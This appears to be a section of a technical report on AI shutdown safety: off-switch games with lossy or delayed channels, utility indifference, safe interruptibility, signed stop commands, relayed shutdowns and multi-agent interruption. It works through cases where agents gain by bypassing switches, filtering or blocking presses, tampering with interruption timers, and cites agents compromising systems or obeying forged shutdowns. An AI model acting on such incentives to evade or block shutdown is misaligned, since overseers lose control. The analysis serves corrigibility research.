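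The robot decides whether to wait using the error rates it believes. If it believes that the channel loses one approval in five, it bypasses a stop-by-default switch that actually works perfectly, and gets 8 instead of the 9 it would have got by waiting. A robot that trusts its switch completely will wait even if the switch wrongly stops half of its good plans, and gets 4.5. An engineer who has measured λ and φ therefore knows how the switch will perform if the robot waits, but not whether the robot will wait.

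When the robot is wrong about its goal, even a tiny φ can be enough to make it avoid the switch. In one of the games in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, the designers have hard-coded the robot to shut down on command at a certain point, and in one case in ten its reward function contains a sign error. The robot assumes that the person gives a random instruction less than 1% of the time. With the sign error, it expects to gain by carrying on, so it sees no harm for a stop to prevent. In the formula above, n is then 0, and any φ greater than 0 makes avoiding the switch better by the robot's estimate. The robot takes a route around the place where the person could stop it. She loses 50 as a result in 5% of games, which is enough to make the game a losing one for her whatever instructions she gives.

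A robot that always bypasses its switch also gets no evidence about whether its distrust is justified. It never asks for approval, so it never sees whether approvals get through. If one of its plans turns out badly, it learns about the plan but not about the channel. Its distrust can therefore persist even if the channel is reliable.

A few answers could be enough to break the circle. Suppose the robot knows that λ is 0 and represents its uncertainty about φ by a Beta(1,4) distribution, a standard way to describe beliefs about an unknown rate. The average is 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2, so in the example with p = 9 and n = 1 the robot bypasses a stop-by-default switch. Each approval that arrives adds 1 to the second parameter, so after k approvals in a row the average is 1 / (5 + k). Four approvals bring it to 1/9, where the robot is indifferent. A fifth brings it to 0.1, where waiting is worth 8.1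 and acting 8, so the robot would choose to wait.

Even with a perfect switch, the robot may not get five approvals in a row. One plan in ten is bad, so the probability of five straight approvals is 0.9⁵, or 59%. When a stop arrives, the robot can't tell whether the person rejected the plan or an approval got lost. After one such stop, its estimate of φ rises from 0.2 to about 0.29, and it needs eight approvals instead of five before it defers again.

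The published game has only one round, so it can't capture any of this. If the robot expected to face the same kind of decision repeatedly, it might wait a few times to learn whether the channel is reliable. By its own estimate, it would lose something with each of the first few waits, starting with 0.8, but every later plan would benefit if the channel proved reliable. With sixty or more similar plans ahead, and no preference for earlier rewards over later ones, the robot would expect the benefits to outweigh the losses, though a robot that judges each plan in isolation would never wait in order to learn.

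*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a different setup with repeated decisions. The person gives an order at every step, and the robot hears it before deciding whether to follow it, so disobeying doesn't cut off the robot's evidence about what she wants. The robot estimates what she wants from all her past orders and does what is best by that estimate. Milli and colleagues prove that the best possible robot of this kind obeys every order only if she never makes mistakes (Theorem 3). In their simulations, the robot becomes less obedient as it learns, until it follows an order only if that order is the best one.

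They also found a way to make the robot's obedience depend less on its opinion of her. The robot can estimate her preferences by finding the ones that make her orders most likely, ignoring its prior beliefs about them. In their model, such a robot takes the same actions even if it is wrong about how error-prone she is, and it is more obedient to the first order than any other robot that acts on an estimate of her preferences. In the off-switch game, it would obey a stop whenever stops were more likely for bad plans than for good ones. It would therefore wait on a line that inverts 20% of answers, even though waiting there is worth 7 and acting is worth 8. This method protects against bad prior beliefs but gives up some value when those beliefs are good.

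### Does the value of information support waiting?

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues based their argument on the value of information. Neth objects that an AI agent might not value information, and that waiting for someone's decision is different from receiving information.

The theorem comes from a 1967 paper by I. J. Good. Suppose that you can observe a signal E before you choose. After each possible signal you pick the option that then looks best, and the average over all signals is at least as good as the best choice without a signal:

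Σ P(E) × max E[U | E] ≥ max E[U]

Both maxima are over the available options. The result is intuitive because you can always ignore the signal. It assumes that the information is free, that it leaves your options unchanged, that you maximise expected utility, and that you are certain to update your probabilities by Bayes' rule.

Neth doubts that AI agents will meet the last two assumptions. Some decision theories, such as Lara Buchak's, give extra weight to bad outcomes, and designers might want a cautious agent to follow one. Such an agent can prefer not to receive information. Take the plan worth 10 or −10 again, with φ = 0.15 and λ = 0, and suppose the agent squares the probability of doing better than the worst outcome, as Buchak's theory allows. The agent values acting at −10 + 0.9² × 20 = 6.2. If it listens, it will switch off at any stop, so listening yields 10 with probability 0.765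 and otherwise nothing. It values that at 0.765² × 10, or about 5.9, so it prefers to act without listening. An agent that maximises expected utility would be willing to listen here, though it would carry on whatever it heard.

The assumption about updating is doubtful because exact Bayesian updating is intractable in general, and Neth adds that any physical system can malfunction. An agent that accounts for this will assign some probability to updating wrongly, and however small that probability is, in some decisions the agent does best to refuse free information. Updating wrongly amounts to a fault at the reception stage of the stop channel. If the robot has a 5% chance of taking "no" for "yes" and the same chance of taking "yes" for "no", the effect on the value of waiting is the same as if the line flipped 5% of answers.

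To illustrate the objection about misleading signals, Neth reuses the example of Alice's hotel but makes Rob more confident. The booking is now worth between −10 and 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking is worth 40.5 if Alice's answer always reflects her preference. If the answer misleads with a probability above about 1.2%, Rob does better to book without asking. The conditions derived above give the same figure, since p is 40.5, n is 0.5, and 0.5/41 is 1.2%. Nearly all of the loss comes from false refusals. At an error rate of 2%, they lower the expected value of asking by 0.81, while false approvals lower it by 0.01. If only false approvals could occur, Rob would always ask.

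Besides a garbled line, Neth considers that Alice might lie, deceive herself or mislead Rob for strategic reasons. In Benavoli and colleagues' version of the game, the person has no incentive to lie to a robot that maximises her utility. This offers some reassurance about strategic deception, but not about self-deception or a garbled line.

Rob meets all of Good's assumptions in this example and still doesn't wait, because if it waits, Alice's answer determines the outcome. Rob can't hear a refusal and book anyway. If it could, listening would never be worse than acting. But Rob would then ignore a stop in exactly the cases where it would otherwise have bypassed the switch, since carrying on after a stop beats obeying under the same condition that makes bypassing beat waiting, φp > (1 − λ)n. In the stop-by-default case with 20% loss, 28 plans in 100 end in silence, and 18 of those are good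 plans whose approval got lost, so a robot free to choose would carry out all 28.

Neth's two objections therefore apply to different machines. If the hardware carries out the person's answer automatically, a robot that expects misleading signals may refuse to ask. If the robot decides what to do with the answer, it may not ask because it is averse to information, or it may lack that aversion, ask, and then ignore the reply. The distinction makes no difference in the original game, because a robot that trusts the answer completely would follow it either way.

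One reply is that a robot should override a signal it has good reason to distrust. Milli and colleagues hold that robots should in the long run decide intelligently when to obey. Neth accepts that Rob's choice is rational given Rob's beliefs, but points out that it now depends on those beliefs, whereas the off-switch game was attractive because designers seemed not to need a correct description of human preferences in advance. In the stop-by-default channel with 20% loss, a robot gains 0.8 per plan by bypassing the switch if 90% of its plans are good. If it is overconfident and only half are good, it still bypasses the switch, which is worth 0 per plan, when waiting would have been worth 4. Milli and colleagues also see this risk, and recommend that designers make robots err on the side of obedience until robots have better models of people.

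Neth sees no reason to expect such failures to be rare, given how often people send misleading signals about what they want. Neth also argues that a single failure could be irreversible, using Russell's example of a robot whose plan to stop climate change would permanently turn the sky orange. But a robot that knows its plan can't be undone and might be terrible has a large n and will wait despite many false stops, so the dangerous case is a robot that underestimates the harm.

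Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, raises a problem that would remain even if the robot always waited for a human decision. People would have to judge well whether to shut an AI system down and then act on that judgement, but they may be tempted to keep it running for its benefits. In the game with faults, this temptation works like a lost stop. It lets bad plans go ahead, though it gives the robot no reason to bypass its switch.

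Clark argues that an agent with a settled goal has an incentive to weaken human control, but accepts that the incentive reverses for an agent that is uncertain about its goal, provided that its uncertainty is well calibrated and that people are rational. The calculations above add a condition about false stops, which becomes harder to meet as the agent learns. In an older objection, which Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) tries to explain, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that an agent that has learned all it can about human preferences has no further reason to defer, even if its conclusions are wrong. With a faulty channel, the agent stops deferring before it has finished learning. A robot that is 90% sure of its plans will defer to a stop-by-default line that loses one approval in fifty, but once it is 99% sure, it will bypass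 the same line.

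## Delay between the command and the stop

In the off-switch game with faults, the person's answer takes effect at once or not at all. Real commands can also take effect late. Suppose a crane run by an AI agent starts swinging its load over a footpath. The foreman notices after four minutes and radios a stop, which takes a minute to get through a bad connection. The agent's software checks for messages only between movements, so it registers the order two minutes later, and lowering the load safely takes another five.

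The delay d starts at the command, so it covers only the last eight of the twelve minutes that people on the footpath were in danger. A perfect radio would have shortened that danger by one minute.

Noticing a problem can take much longer than that. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI's agents compromised parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, between 11 and 13 July 2026. OpenAI didn't detect suspicious internal activity until 19 July. The next day, it concluded that this activity was probably related to the compromise and began containment.

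The three main models leave these delays out. Utility indifference models one button press and one response to it, safe interruptibility applies an interruption in the same step as the signal for it, and the off-switch game never penalizes the robot for waiting. The calculations below add delays to these models and do not appear in the papers.

### Carrying on until the press arrives

Until a utility-indifferent agent observes a press, it acts as a pure U_N-agent. If the press takes d steps to arrive, the agent pursues its old task for d more steps. An agent that deletes one email per step deletes d more emails. If it is spreading a faulty update and the number of affected machines doubles at every step, a delay of ten steps multiplies the damage by about a thousand. The agent never resists the stop, but it also won't give up any progress on its task to shorten the delay by, for instance,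 checking its messages more often.

Delay also complicates the correction f. Soares and colleagues note that if the agent acts and observes many times, f needs a bonus and a penalty for every partial history, meaning every possible record of actions and observations so far. With two possible actions and two possible observations per step, there are over a million partial histories after ten steps. The agent only has to compute the correction for its current history, but it has to do so correctly.

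Suppose the designers base the compensation on the moment when the person presses the button, but the agent receives the message some steps later. At the press, the agent expected 10 from its normal task. By the time the message is due, the task has gone well and the agent expects 12. If a shutdown is worth 0, the compensation is 2 too low. By the earlier formula, v_N + p × (f′ − f), the agent gains 0.02 for each percentage point by which it lowers the probability that a press gets through, so it has a reason to block the message. If its expected value had fallen from 10 to 6 instead, it would gain from receiving the message. The designers therefore have to calculate the compensation from the history at the moment the agent observes the press.

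Even a correct f does not make the agent indifferent to the delay. If a task takes 100 steps and people are equally likely to press at any of them, a delay of five steps means that one press in twenty arrives after the task is over and is, for the agent, a lost press. In the example of two worlds worth 10 and 4, with presses only in the better one, this raises the agent's expected utility from 4 to about 4.29, so it would give up as much as 0.29 in expected utility for a slower line. The agent also gains by hurrying. If it finishes ten steps early and the timing of the presses doesn't change, 15 presses in 100 come too late, and its expected utility rises to 4.78. This assumes that the agent can't tell the two worlds apart before the end. If people press only in the worse world, the agent prefers a faster line and has a reason to work more slowly.

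### A stop that arrives in a different place

A safely interruptible agent learns the same policy whether or not its stops arrive late. Orseau and Armstrong let the initiation function depend on the whole history, so a press delayed by d steps is an interruption triggered by the state of the world d steps ago. In their proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa, they assume that interruptions depend only on the current state, but they add that most of the results don't need this assumption, because a dependence on the past changes the agent's policy and not its environment.

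A delay can change the effect of an interruption. Suppose an operator sees a forklift coming and presses the stop button while the warehouse robot is still two steps from the forklift lane. If the stop takes effect two steps later, the robot halts in the forklift's path. An order to reverse can be even worse if the robot has turned round by then. An interruption policy that responds to the robot's current surroundings, such as "leave the lane by the shortest way", copes better with delay than one that prescribes a fixed movement.

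If the order to resume is equally late, the robot stands still for the right length of time but starts and ends the stop late. With d = 10, it runs for ten steps when it should be standing and then stands for ten when it should be running. An engineer who compared only the total length of the stops would not detect the delay.

If the operator's reaction and the radio link together take 1.5 seconds, a robot moving at 2 metres per second travels 3 metres before the stop command reaches it. People who work near such a robot would like it to slow down so that a stop can still help. The possibility of being stopped gives a safely interruptible robot no reason to slow down, because it learns to act as if it won't be stopped.

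Learning from the stops could make things worse, though. If the stop arrives after three steps, a robot that takes four steps to cross the lane can avoid it by learning to cross in two. Sarsa would learn to value speed as a way to avoid the stop, while Q-learning would not. Orseau and Armstrong say interruption can be used to take control of a misbehaving robot before it does something irreversible. A late stop may be useless for that purpose, even if the robot goes on to learn its task well.

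### Interruptions announced in advance

Delay can be useful if the agent knows about it. Orseau and Armstrong end their paper by considering interruptions that happen every night at 2am for an hour, or that the operator announces ahead of time. The agent should accept the interruption and arrange its work so that the interruption does little damage. They suggest this may need "a completely different solution".

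An example shows why their own solution doesn't cover this case. A robot can unload a refrigerated lorry, which takes two hours. The job is worth 10 if the robot starts at 1am, or 9 if it starts at 3am, because the food has warmed up a little. If the robot breaks off halfway, the food spoils and the job is worth nothing. The robot can also sort boxes, which earns 2 per hour and which it can stop at any time. If nobody interrupts it, the robot can earn 14 by 5am by unloading first and then sorting.

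With an interruption from 2am to 3am, the best plan is to sort for an hour, stand still for an hour and then unload, for a total of 11. Every night, a safely interruptible robot instead starts unloading the lorry at 1am, ruins the food, and earns 4 from sorting afterwards. Q-learning values a half-unloaded lorry by the best available action, which is to carry on unloading, and assigns the loss to the action of standing still. Even if the robot has a clock and a perfect record of past interruptions, its estimates give it no reason to wait.

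More training wouldn't help, because the definition rules out preparing for an interruption. It compares the agent with the best policy in a world without further interruptions. In that world, leaving the lorry until 3am earns at most 13 instead of 14, so a robot that prepares for the interruption earns less than the best policy. Utility indifference also gives the agent no reason to prepare, since the agent plans as if nobody will press the button.

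A robot that counts interruptions as part of its task would prepare for them and earn 11. But it would earn 14 if it could stop the clock that triggers the interruption, so it has an incentive of 3 to tamper. The incentive would be 10 for a robot that could earn only 4 without tampering. Good preparation therefore reduces the incentive, but removes it only when the interruption doesn't lower the robot's earnings.

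One solution would be to make the schedule unriggable, in the sense used for Armstrong's random devices. If nothing the robot does can change when the power goes off, it can plan around a 2am shutdown as it would plan around nightfall. The difficulty then shifts to the timer, which the robot must be unable to affect and must believe it is unable to affect. This solution also works only for stops that people can schedule, which excludes emergency stops.

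### What waiting costs in the off-switch game

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* points out that in the game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the AI loses nothing by getting human feedback, because waiting for approval doesn't lower a plan's value.

Suppose instead that the answer takes d steps and that each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The discount may reflect a preference for earlier rewards, or a chance of 1 − γ per step that the opportunity disappears, as when someone else books the hotel room. As before, p is the expected gain from good plans and n the expected loss from bad ones. If the person judges correctly and no messages get lost:

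- Waiting yields γ^d × p.
- Acting yields p − n.
- Switching off yields 0.

Waiting d steps is worth γ^d × p and acting immediately is worth p − n, so waiting is better when n > (1 − γ^d) × p. With p = 9, n = 1 and γ = 0.99, acting is worth 8, waiting 11 steps is worth 8.06, and waiting 12 steps is worth 7.98. The robot therefore defers if the answer takes up to 11 steps and bypasses the switch if it takes longer.

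The expression 1 − γ^d replaces the false-stop rate φ in the condition for a faulty switch. To this robot, an answer that takes 11 steps is as bad as a switch that wrongly stops 10.5% of good plans. The two faults also add up. If the switch also stops one good plan in twenty by mistake, the robot waits only 6 steps. But delay alone never makes the robot switch itself off, because a discounted gain is still better than nothing.

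The table shows the longest delay that the robot accepts when the plan is worth 10 or −10.

| Probability that the plan is good | Longest wait, γ = 0.99 | Longest wait, γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 109 steps | 1,098 steps |
| 90% | 11 steps | 117 steps |
| 99% | 1 step | 10 steps |
| 99.9% | 0 steps | 1 step |

A robot that is 99% sure of its plan but expects to lose 1,000 if the plan is wrong will wait for any length of time, because acting alone has negative expected value.

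The time a person has to answer depends on how long each step lasts. If γ is 0.99 per hour, the robot that is 90% sure gives a person 11 hours to answer, which is longer than most working days, but if γ is 0.99 per second, it gives her 11 seconds, which is hardly enough to read the question. A designer who speeds up an agent and keeps the same discount per step therefore gives people less time to answer.

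The robot could also start its plan while the person decides, and stop if she tells it to. Suppose the plan runs for 100 steps, does its good or harm at an even rate, and her answer arrives after 20 steps. A bad plan then does a fifth of its harm, so allowing the stop is worth 9 − 0.2 = 8.8 (leaving discounting aside), and the robot has no reason to disable the switch. If the robot has to stand idle for those 20 steps instead, waiting is worth only 7.36, and it bypasses the switch. Continuing by default keeps the robot deferential here, as it did with lost messages, but it doesn't help if the plan does its harm in the first step.

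### When answers cost something

Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, examine what happens to the off-switch result when giving feedback takes time and effort. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the family of games that includes the off-switch game, a robot has to learn what a person wants. The person has to consider each proposal while the robot waits, so if it asks before every action, the total time and effort grow in proportion to the number of actions. Freedman and Gleave give the example of a household robot that picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a cushion only after asking whether it should shut off. The optimal robot in this game will sometimes act on an uncertain plan without asking, although it still shuts off if someone tells it to. They doubt that anyone wants a robot that asks constantly, and propose treating corrigibility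 as a matter of degree.

Freedman and Gleave also find that adding rounds can make a robot delay its own shutdown. Suppose a game lasts 100 rounds and offers two actions, one worth −1 and one worth 1. The robot proposes the bad one first and the person tells it to shut off. In a one-round game it would comply, but with 99 rounds left it does better to skip its turn and then propose the other action. They see some protection in this near-corrigible behaviour because the robot still avoids the action the person rejected. Giving the person a third answer, "wait", solves the problem, because the robot can then infer from "shut off" that it has nothing better to offer.

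Sometimes the person won't oversee the robot until it has warned her. In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, a warehouse robot's sensors detect a damaged shelf bracket that the operator can't see. She trusts the robot because she thinks the planned grasp is worth 49 on average, but with the damaged bracket it is worth −840. Each request for oversight lowers the payoff by 100. She has to decide whether she is willing to intervene before she knows whether the robot is asking, so a request can change her mind only for the next round. The first request therefore comes too late to protect the first stack. If it convinces her, a second request lowers the payoff by another 100 but prevents a loss of 840, so warning her can still be worthwhile over two rounds.

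A request may also have to wait behind others. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person, who is available only some of the time and answers one question at a time. The agents need missing information, not permission, and the model separately penalizes unfinished work, each notification and each answer. An agent with other work can benefit from asking earlier, because it can keep working while its question is in the queue. Which question she should answer first depends on the whole queue, so no ranking that scores each agent separately is always best.

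In the off-switch game, waiting in a queue for the person's approval can make a robot stop deferring, even if the switch and the robot are unchanged and the person judges every plan correctly. Suppose the person is free one step in five, and every robot has p = 9, n = 1 and γ = 0.99. The first robot in the queue waits 5 steps on average, the second 10 and the third 15. Waiting is worth 8.57 to the first robot and 8.16 to the second, but only 7.76 to the third, which therefore acts without asking. Asking early helps where it is possible, because a robot with 15 steps of harmless work to do before its plan begins will usually lose little by waiting for approval.

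### Shutdowns that take hours

Soares and colleagues mention a building site where stopping is itself a long task. If the agent gives up control of all its heavy machinery as soon as it receives the signal, it may endanger people nearby. If it has to take down everything it has started to build, parts of the agent must stay active for hours or days. U_S would then have to guide the agent while it is still operating cranes, whereas in their model shutting down is a single action that takes no time, so U_S only has to reward that action.

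If U_S penalizes each hour the agent stays active after the shutdown command, the size of the penalty determines how long it continues. Suppose lowering a hanging load takes an hour and avoids an expected harm of 50, while dismantling unsafe scaffolding takes another 20 hours and avoids an expected harm of 5. With a penalty of 1 per hour, the agent lowers the load and leaves the scaffolding. With a penalty of 0.1, it also dismantles the scaffolding, and with a penalty of 60, it drops the load. The right penalty depends on how dangerous it is to let the agent continue, but someone who has just pressed the button may have learned only that it is more dangerous than she thought. Soares and colleagues add that any rule requiring the agent to dispose of dangerous materials could lead it to satisfy the wording in ways nobody intended.

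Before anyone presses the shutdown button, a utility-indifferent agent has no reason to keep the eventual shutdown short. For example, it will work on three half-finished walls at once if that saves a little time, even if making the site safe after the press takes three days instead of one. This is the same problem as in Theorem 6, except that the harm is spread over time.

An operator can't easily tell a slow shutdown from a lost stop command, because the machines keep moving in both cases. If she waits, she may give a disobedient agent more time to act, but if she cuts the power, she may drop a load that the agent was about to lower. An acknowledgement with an expected finishing time would help her decide, as long as it came from the agent and the agent was really stopping.

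## Interception, forgery and relayed commands

A stop command helps only if it reaches the agent, and an acknowledgement helps the operator only if the agent sent it. An interceptor, either an outsider or the agent itself, can interfere with both. We assume the operator is honest and presses the button only when she wants the agent to stop, so any deception happens between her and the agent. The calculations below extend the published models unless we name a source.

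### When the agent can block a command

An agent could block a command before the person presses the button, while the message is travelling, or after receiving it. In the off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, only the first is possible, because the rules guarantee that the person's answer takes effect once the robot has chosen to wait.

Letting the robot read stop commands and choose whether to obey them would change little if it knew they were authentic. In the example of the plan that is worth 10 with probability 0.9 and −10 with probability 0.1, a stop command from a person who judges correctly means that the plan is bad. Continuing is then worth −10 and stopping is worth 0, so the robot obeys, even though it was 90% sure beforehand that the plan was good.

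The robot also obeys a person who sometimes makes mistakes. If she misjudges 6% of plans, then out of 1,000 plans she stops 94 of the 100 bad ones and 54 of the 900 good ones. Carrying on after a stop is therefore worth an average of 10 × (54 − 94) / 148, or about −2.7. As with a faulty line, the robot would ignore a stop only where it would have bypassed the switch anyway.

A second source of information can give a robot a reason to disable an off switch that it would otherwise leave alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot might disable the switch, consult the other source and then decide for itself. It gains nothing by this if the channel is perfect and the person never errs. Suppose instead that the channel stops one good plan in ten by mistake. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 and acting at once is worth 8, so the robot waits. If it can run a test that judges 95% of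 plans correctly, disabling the switch and relying on the test is worth 0.95 × 9 − 0.05 × 1 = 8.5, which is more than waiting is worth.

Utility indifference allows blocking at all three moments but treats a blocked press as no press. Theorem 4 of Soares and colleagues therefore covers both of the first two moments, and the agent won't give up any v_N just to make an observed press less likely. After observing a press, the agent gains nothing by ignoring it.

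However, an agent that can choose which presses to block can raise v_N itself. Suppose people press half the time in each of two equally likely worlds, worth 10 and 4. Cutting the wire leaves v_N, the average over cases without an observed press, at 7. A filter that blocks presses only in the better world raises it to 8, because out of 200 cases, the 150 without an observed press now include all 100 worth 10 and only 50 worth 4. The agent would therefore give up as much as 1 unit of value to install the filter, but nothing to cut the wire. The filter must be able to tell the worlds apart when a press comes, even if the agent can't do so when it installs the filter.

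The person may also react differently to a blocked message than to a prevented press. Suppose she presses only in the world worth 10, so that cutting the wire raises the average from 4 to 7. If her press has no effect, she may pull out the plug, which reduces U_N to 0. If she always does, the average after cutting the wire is (4 + 0) / 2 = 2, and the agent leaves the wire alone. It cuts the wire only if she pulls the plug less than 60% of the time. Hiding the problem from her, so that she never presses, still yields 7. A plug within reach can therefore deter the agent from cutting the wire, but the agent still has a reason to prevent the press.

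| Model | Before the press | While the message travels | After reception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-switch game | The robot can disable the switch | No such option | No such option |
| Utility indifference | Possible, and can raise v_N | Possible, and can raise v_N | Possible, but the agent gains nothing |
| Safe interruptibility | Possible, but Q-learning has no reason to do it | Possible, but Q-learning has no reason to do it | The agent ignores a share of commands by design |

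The last row assumes that the interruption works by overriding the agent's actions and that the learning algorithm records those actions correctly.

### Jamming and forgery

An outsider can block messages by jamming a channel, or can forge them. On a continue-by-default channel, jamming a stop command causes a lost stop, and forging one causes a false stop. On a stop-by-default channel, jamming a permission to continue causes a false stop, and forging one can keep an agent running after its operator has withdrawn her permission. An attacker who wants the agent to keep running therefore has to jam a continue-by-default channel or forge permissions on a stop-by-default one.

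Forgery can be very easy. *The Law of Stop* (2026) describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges on the instructions of a stranger who had only changed his display name to match the owner's. The message arrived unaltered, but the agent mistakenly treated the name as proof of identity.

False stops can also help an attacker who wants the agent to escape supervision. In the off-switch example, an attacker who jams 12 in 100 approvals on a stop-by-default channel raises the loss rate above the robot's limit of one in nine. Once the robot has learned this rate, it bypasses the switch. The attacker can then stop jamming, because the robot no longer asks for approval and so won't notice that the jamming has ended. On a continue-by-default channel, forged stops have the same effect if they block more than one good plan in nine.

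A digital signature protects against forgery because only the holder of a secret key can produce it for a given message, while others can check it. Orseau and Armstrong mention a digitally signed message as an alternative to the red button. They want an agent to be interruptible only in the ways its designers specify, not by anyone at any time.

In the off-switch game, signatures give the robot a reason to obey genuine stops. Suppose a forger sends stop commands for one plan in five, whether the plan is good or bad. Out of 1,000 plans, the robot receives a stop for all 100 bad ones and for 180 good ones. If it can't tell who sent a stop, carrying on is worth an average of 10 × (180 − 100) / 280, or about 2.9, so it ignores both genuine and forged stops. If the person signs her commands, the robot can infer from a valid signature that the plan is bad, and it obeys.

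The signature has to cover more than the word "stop", or an attacker could record a genuine command and resend it later. A recorded permission would be especially useful to an attacker on a stop-by-default channel. Biyani and colleagues use signatures that cover the full request, the task it refers to and the time of issue.

Signatures could also make it harder for an agent to forge its own shutdown command, which a utility-indifferent agent may want to do after bad luck. But the person would have to hold the key, for instance on a card that she inserts before pressing the button. If the button's circuit signed every press, a press by a mechanical arm would get a valid signature too.

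Checking signatures creates new ways for a genuine stop command to fail. If noise on the line damages one signed command in fifty and the agent rejects it, λ is at least 0.02. A passer-by who sees a crane swinging its load towards someone cannot send a valid stop command without a key. A designer could require signatures for remote commands and put an emergency button that needs no signature next to the machine, but anyone who reaches the button could then cause a false stop.

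Signatures don't prevent jamming, since a jammer doesn't need to read or imitate the message. A valid signature also doesn't ensure that the agent stops, since Orseau and Armstrong's learning agents ignore some authentic commands by design.

Among the language models that Biyani and colleagues tested, GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 complied with at least 99.7% of signed shutdown requests on every set of tasks. Without signatures, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32 forged requests. Qwen 3.8 27B obeyed none of the forged requests, but it also failed to comply with nearly half of the genuine ones on command-line tasks.

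### Commands that pass through other machines

Many commands pass through several machines before they reach the one that has to stop. If each of 20 machines in a chain passes a command on with probability 0.99, the command reaches the end with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. For the whole chain to deliver 99% of commands, each machine would have to pass on about 99.95% of the commands it receives.

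The arrangement of the machines also affects how many agents miss a shutdown command. Suppose 20 agents all have to stop, and each message between two machines has a 1% chance of being lost. All 20 receive the command 82% of the time, whether the person sends it to each agent separately or the agents pass it along a chain. With separate commands, an average of 0.2 agents keep running. In a chain, one lost message leaves every later agent running, so the average is about two. When a message is lost, an average of about 11 agents keep running in the chain, compared with about one when each gets its own command.

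Each relay is also a place to intercept the command. A signature lets the last machine verify the command whoever relayed it, but any machine in the chain can still drop it. A utility-indifferent agent that builds the relays itself won't give up anything to make them reliable, just as it won't give up anything to make its successors obey.

Sometimes the stop command has to catch up with work the agent has already passed on. Suppose a task moves to a new machine every two steps, and the command is sent after it ten steps later, moving one machine per step. The task is then five machines ahead, and the command catches up at the tenth machine. If the task moves as fast as the command, the command never catches up.

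Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe a case in which an agent's work can continue after a shutdown that appears successful. The agent has made a reservation with an outside service and queued a message about it. The controller receives confirmation of the cancellation, withdraws the agent's credentials and sees its process exit. But the queue has already accepted the message, so a remote worker can still act on the reservation. Shutting down the worker too might interrupt work it is doing for someone else.

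Asking every machine whether it has finished doesn't establish that the whole task has finished, either. One service may correctly report an empty outgoing queue just before it sends a message, and another may correctly report an empty incoming queue just before it accepts that message. Zhu and Wang therefore match the messages sent against those received. They also withdraw the authority behind the agent's work and have each outside service install a "fence", which refuses any later action that depends on that authority. In their tests, an already scheduled action went through in two runs that used only cancellation and in one that only withdrew authority. It was rejected in the two runs that combined the withdrawal with a fence. A fence can block an action without reaching the running task because it operates at the service where the action would take effect. If evidence is missing, their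 protocol returns "indeterminate" and never treats a timeout as success.

Stopping an agent can start new work. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) discusses an agent that sends a regular signal, with another task programmed to start if the signal disappears. Stopping the agent ends the signal and so starts the task, unless someone disables the task first. The paper also warns that if records of delegated tasks are incomplete, a shutdown may have to interrupt unrelated work. An operator who wants to avoid lost stops then has to accept some false ones.

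### Learning from other agents' interruptions

When several agents learn together, interrupting one can change what another learns. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by El Mhamdi and colleagues, gives the example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes, but not when Bob's car is close behind, because he fears a collision. Braking slows both cars down, so they learn that they make better progress when Bob's car follows too closely. The cars have thus learned to prevent Adam from using his controls, even though the controls work, and when it snows he wants to brake but doesn't dare to.

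Orseau and Armstrong's definition of safe interruptibility is hard to apply here because it requires an agent to approach the best possible policy. The best policy for one car depends on what the other does, and agents that learn together may never settle on a stable combination of policies. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore define *dynamic safe interruptibility* in terms of individual learning steps. For any pattern of interruptions, there must be a sequence of θ that approaches 1 and still lets the agents try every combination of actions in every state infinitely often. The way an estimate changes must also not depend on θ, given the agents' current estimates, the state and the action taken.

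This guarantees less than the original definition, because interruptions may still make some situations more common than others and so influence which of several stable outcomes the agents reach.

If every agent observes the actions of all the others, Q-learning meets the definition (Theorem 2). An agent can then tell that a poor result came from the other car's braking, whoever caused the braking. But it has to estimate a value for every combination of actions. With 20 agents and four actions each, there are about 1.1 trillion combinations in every state.

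Independent learners keep estimates only for their own actions, so they need far fewer estimates. However, El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that independent Q-learners do not meet the definition (Theorem 3). In their counterexample, two agents, a and b, each choose 0 or 1. Both earn 1 if their choices match and nothing if they don't. Interruptions force agent a to choose 0 and agent b to choose 1. Since agent a doesn't see what agent b does, its estimate for choosing 0 depends on how often interruptions force agent b to choose 1.

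The effect can be large. Suppose, as an invented example, that only b gets interrupted, in 90% of steps, and that b chooses 0 in 95% of the others. Choosing 0 then benefits a in only 0.1 × 0.95 = 9.5% of steps. Agent a therefore learns to choose 1, which is wrong 95% of the time when b is not interrupted.

The remedy is to discard experience from interrupted steps. After each step, every agent receives a signal indicating whether any agent was interrupted. If one was, no agent learns from that step. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that independent learners with a suitable learning rule then meet the definition (Theorem 4). In the example, agent a learns only from the steps in which agent b is not interrupted, where choosing 0 is rewarded 95% of the time.

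If an operator tries to interrupt every agent at every step, the agents can learn only from steps in which all of them ignore her, and these can be very rare. At step one million, with the logarithmic schedule and c′ = 1, each agent ignores 7.2% of interruptions. At that rate, two agents both ignore her in 0.5% of steps, and five agents all ignore her in about two steps per million. El Mhamdi and colleagues describe constant interruption as the worst case and expect faster schedules to work in practice.

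The remedy also depends on the channel that reports interruptions. Suppose this channel fails to report some of b's interruptions, so that a learns from those steps as if b had chosen freely. The table shows how often choosing 0 is rewarded in the steps that a keeps.

| Interruptions not reported | b interrupted in 10% of steps | b interrupted in 90% of steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 95% |
| 5% | 94% | 66% |
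| 10% | 94% | 50% |
| 20% | 93% | 34% |
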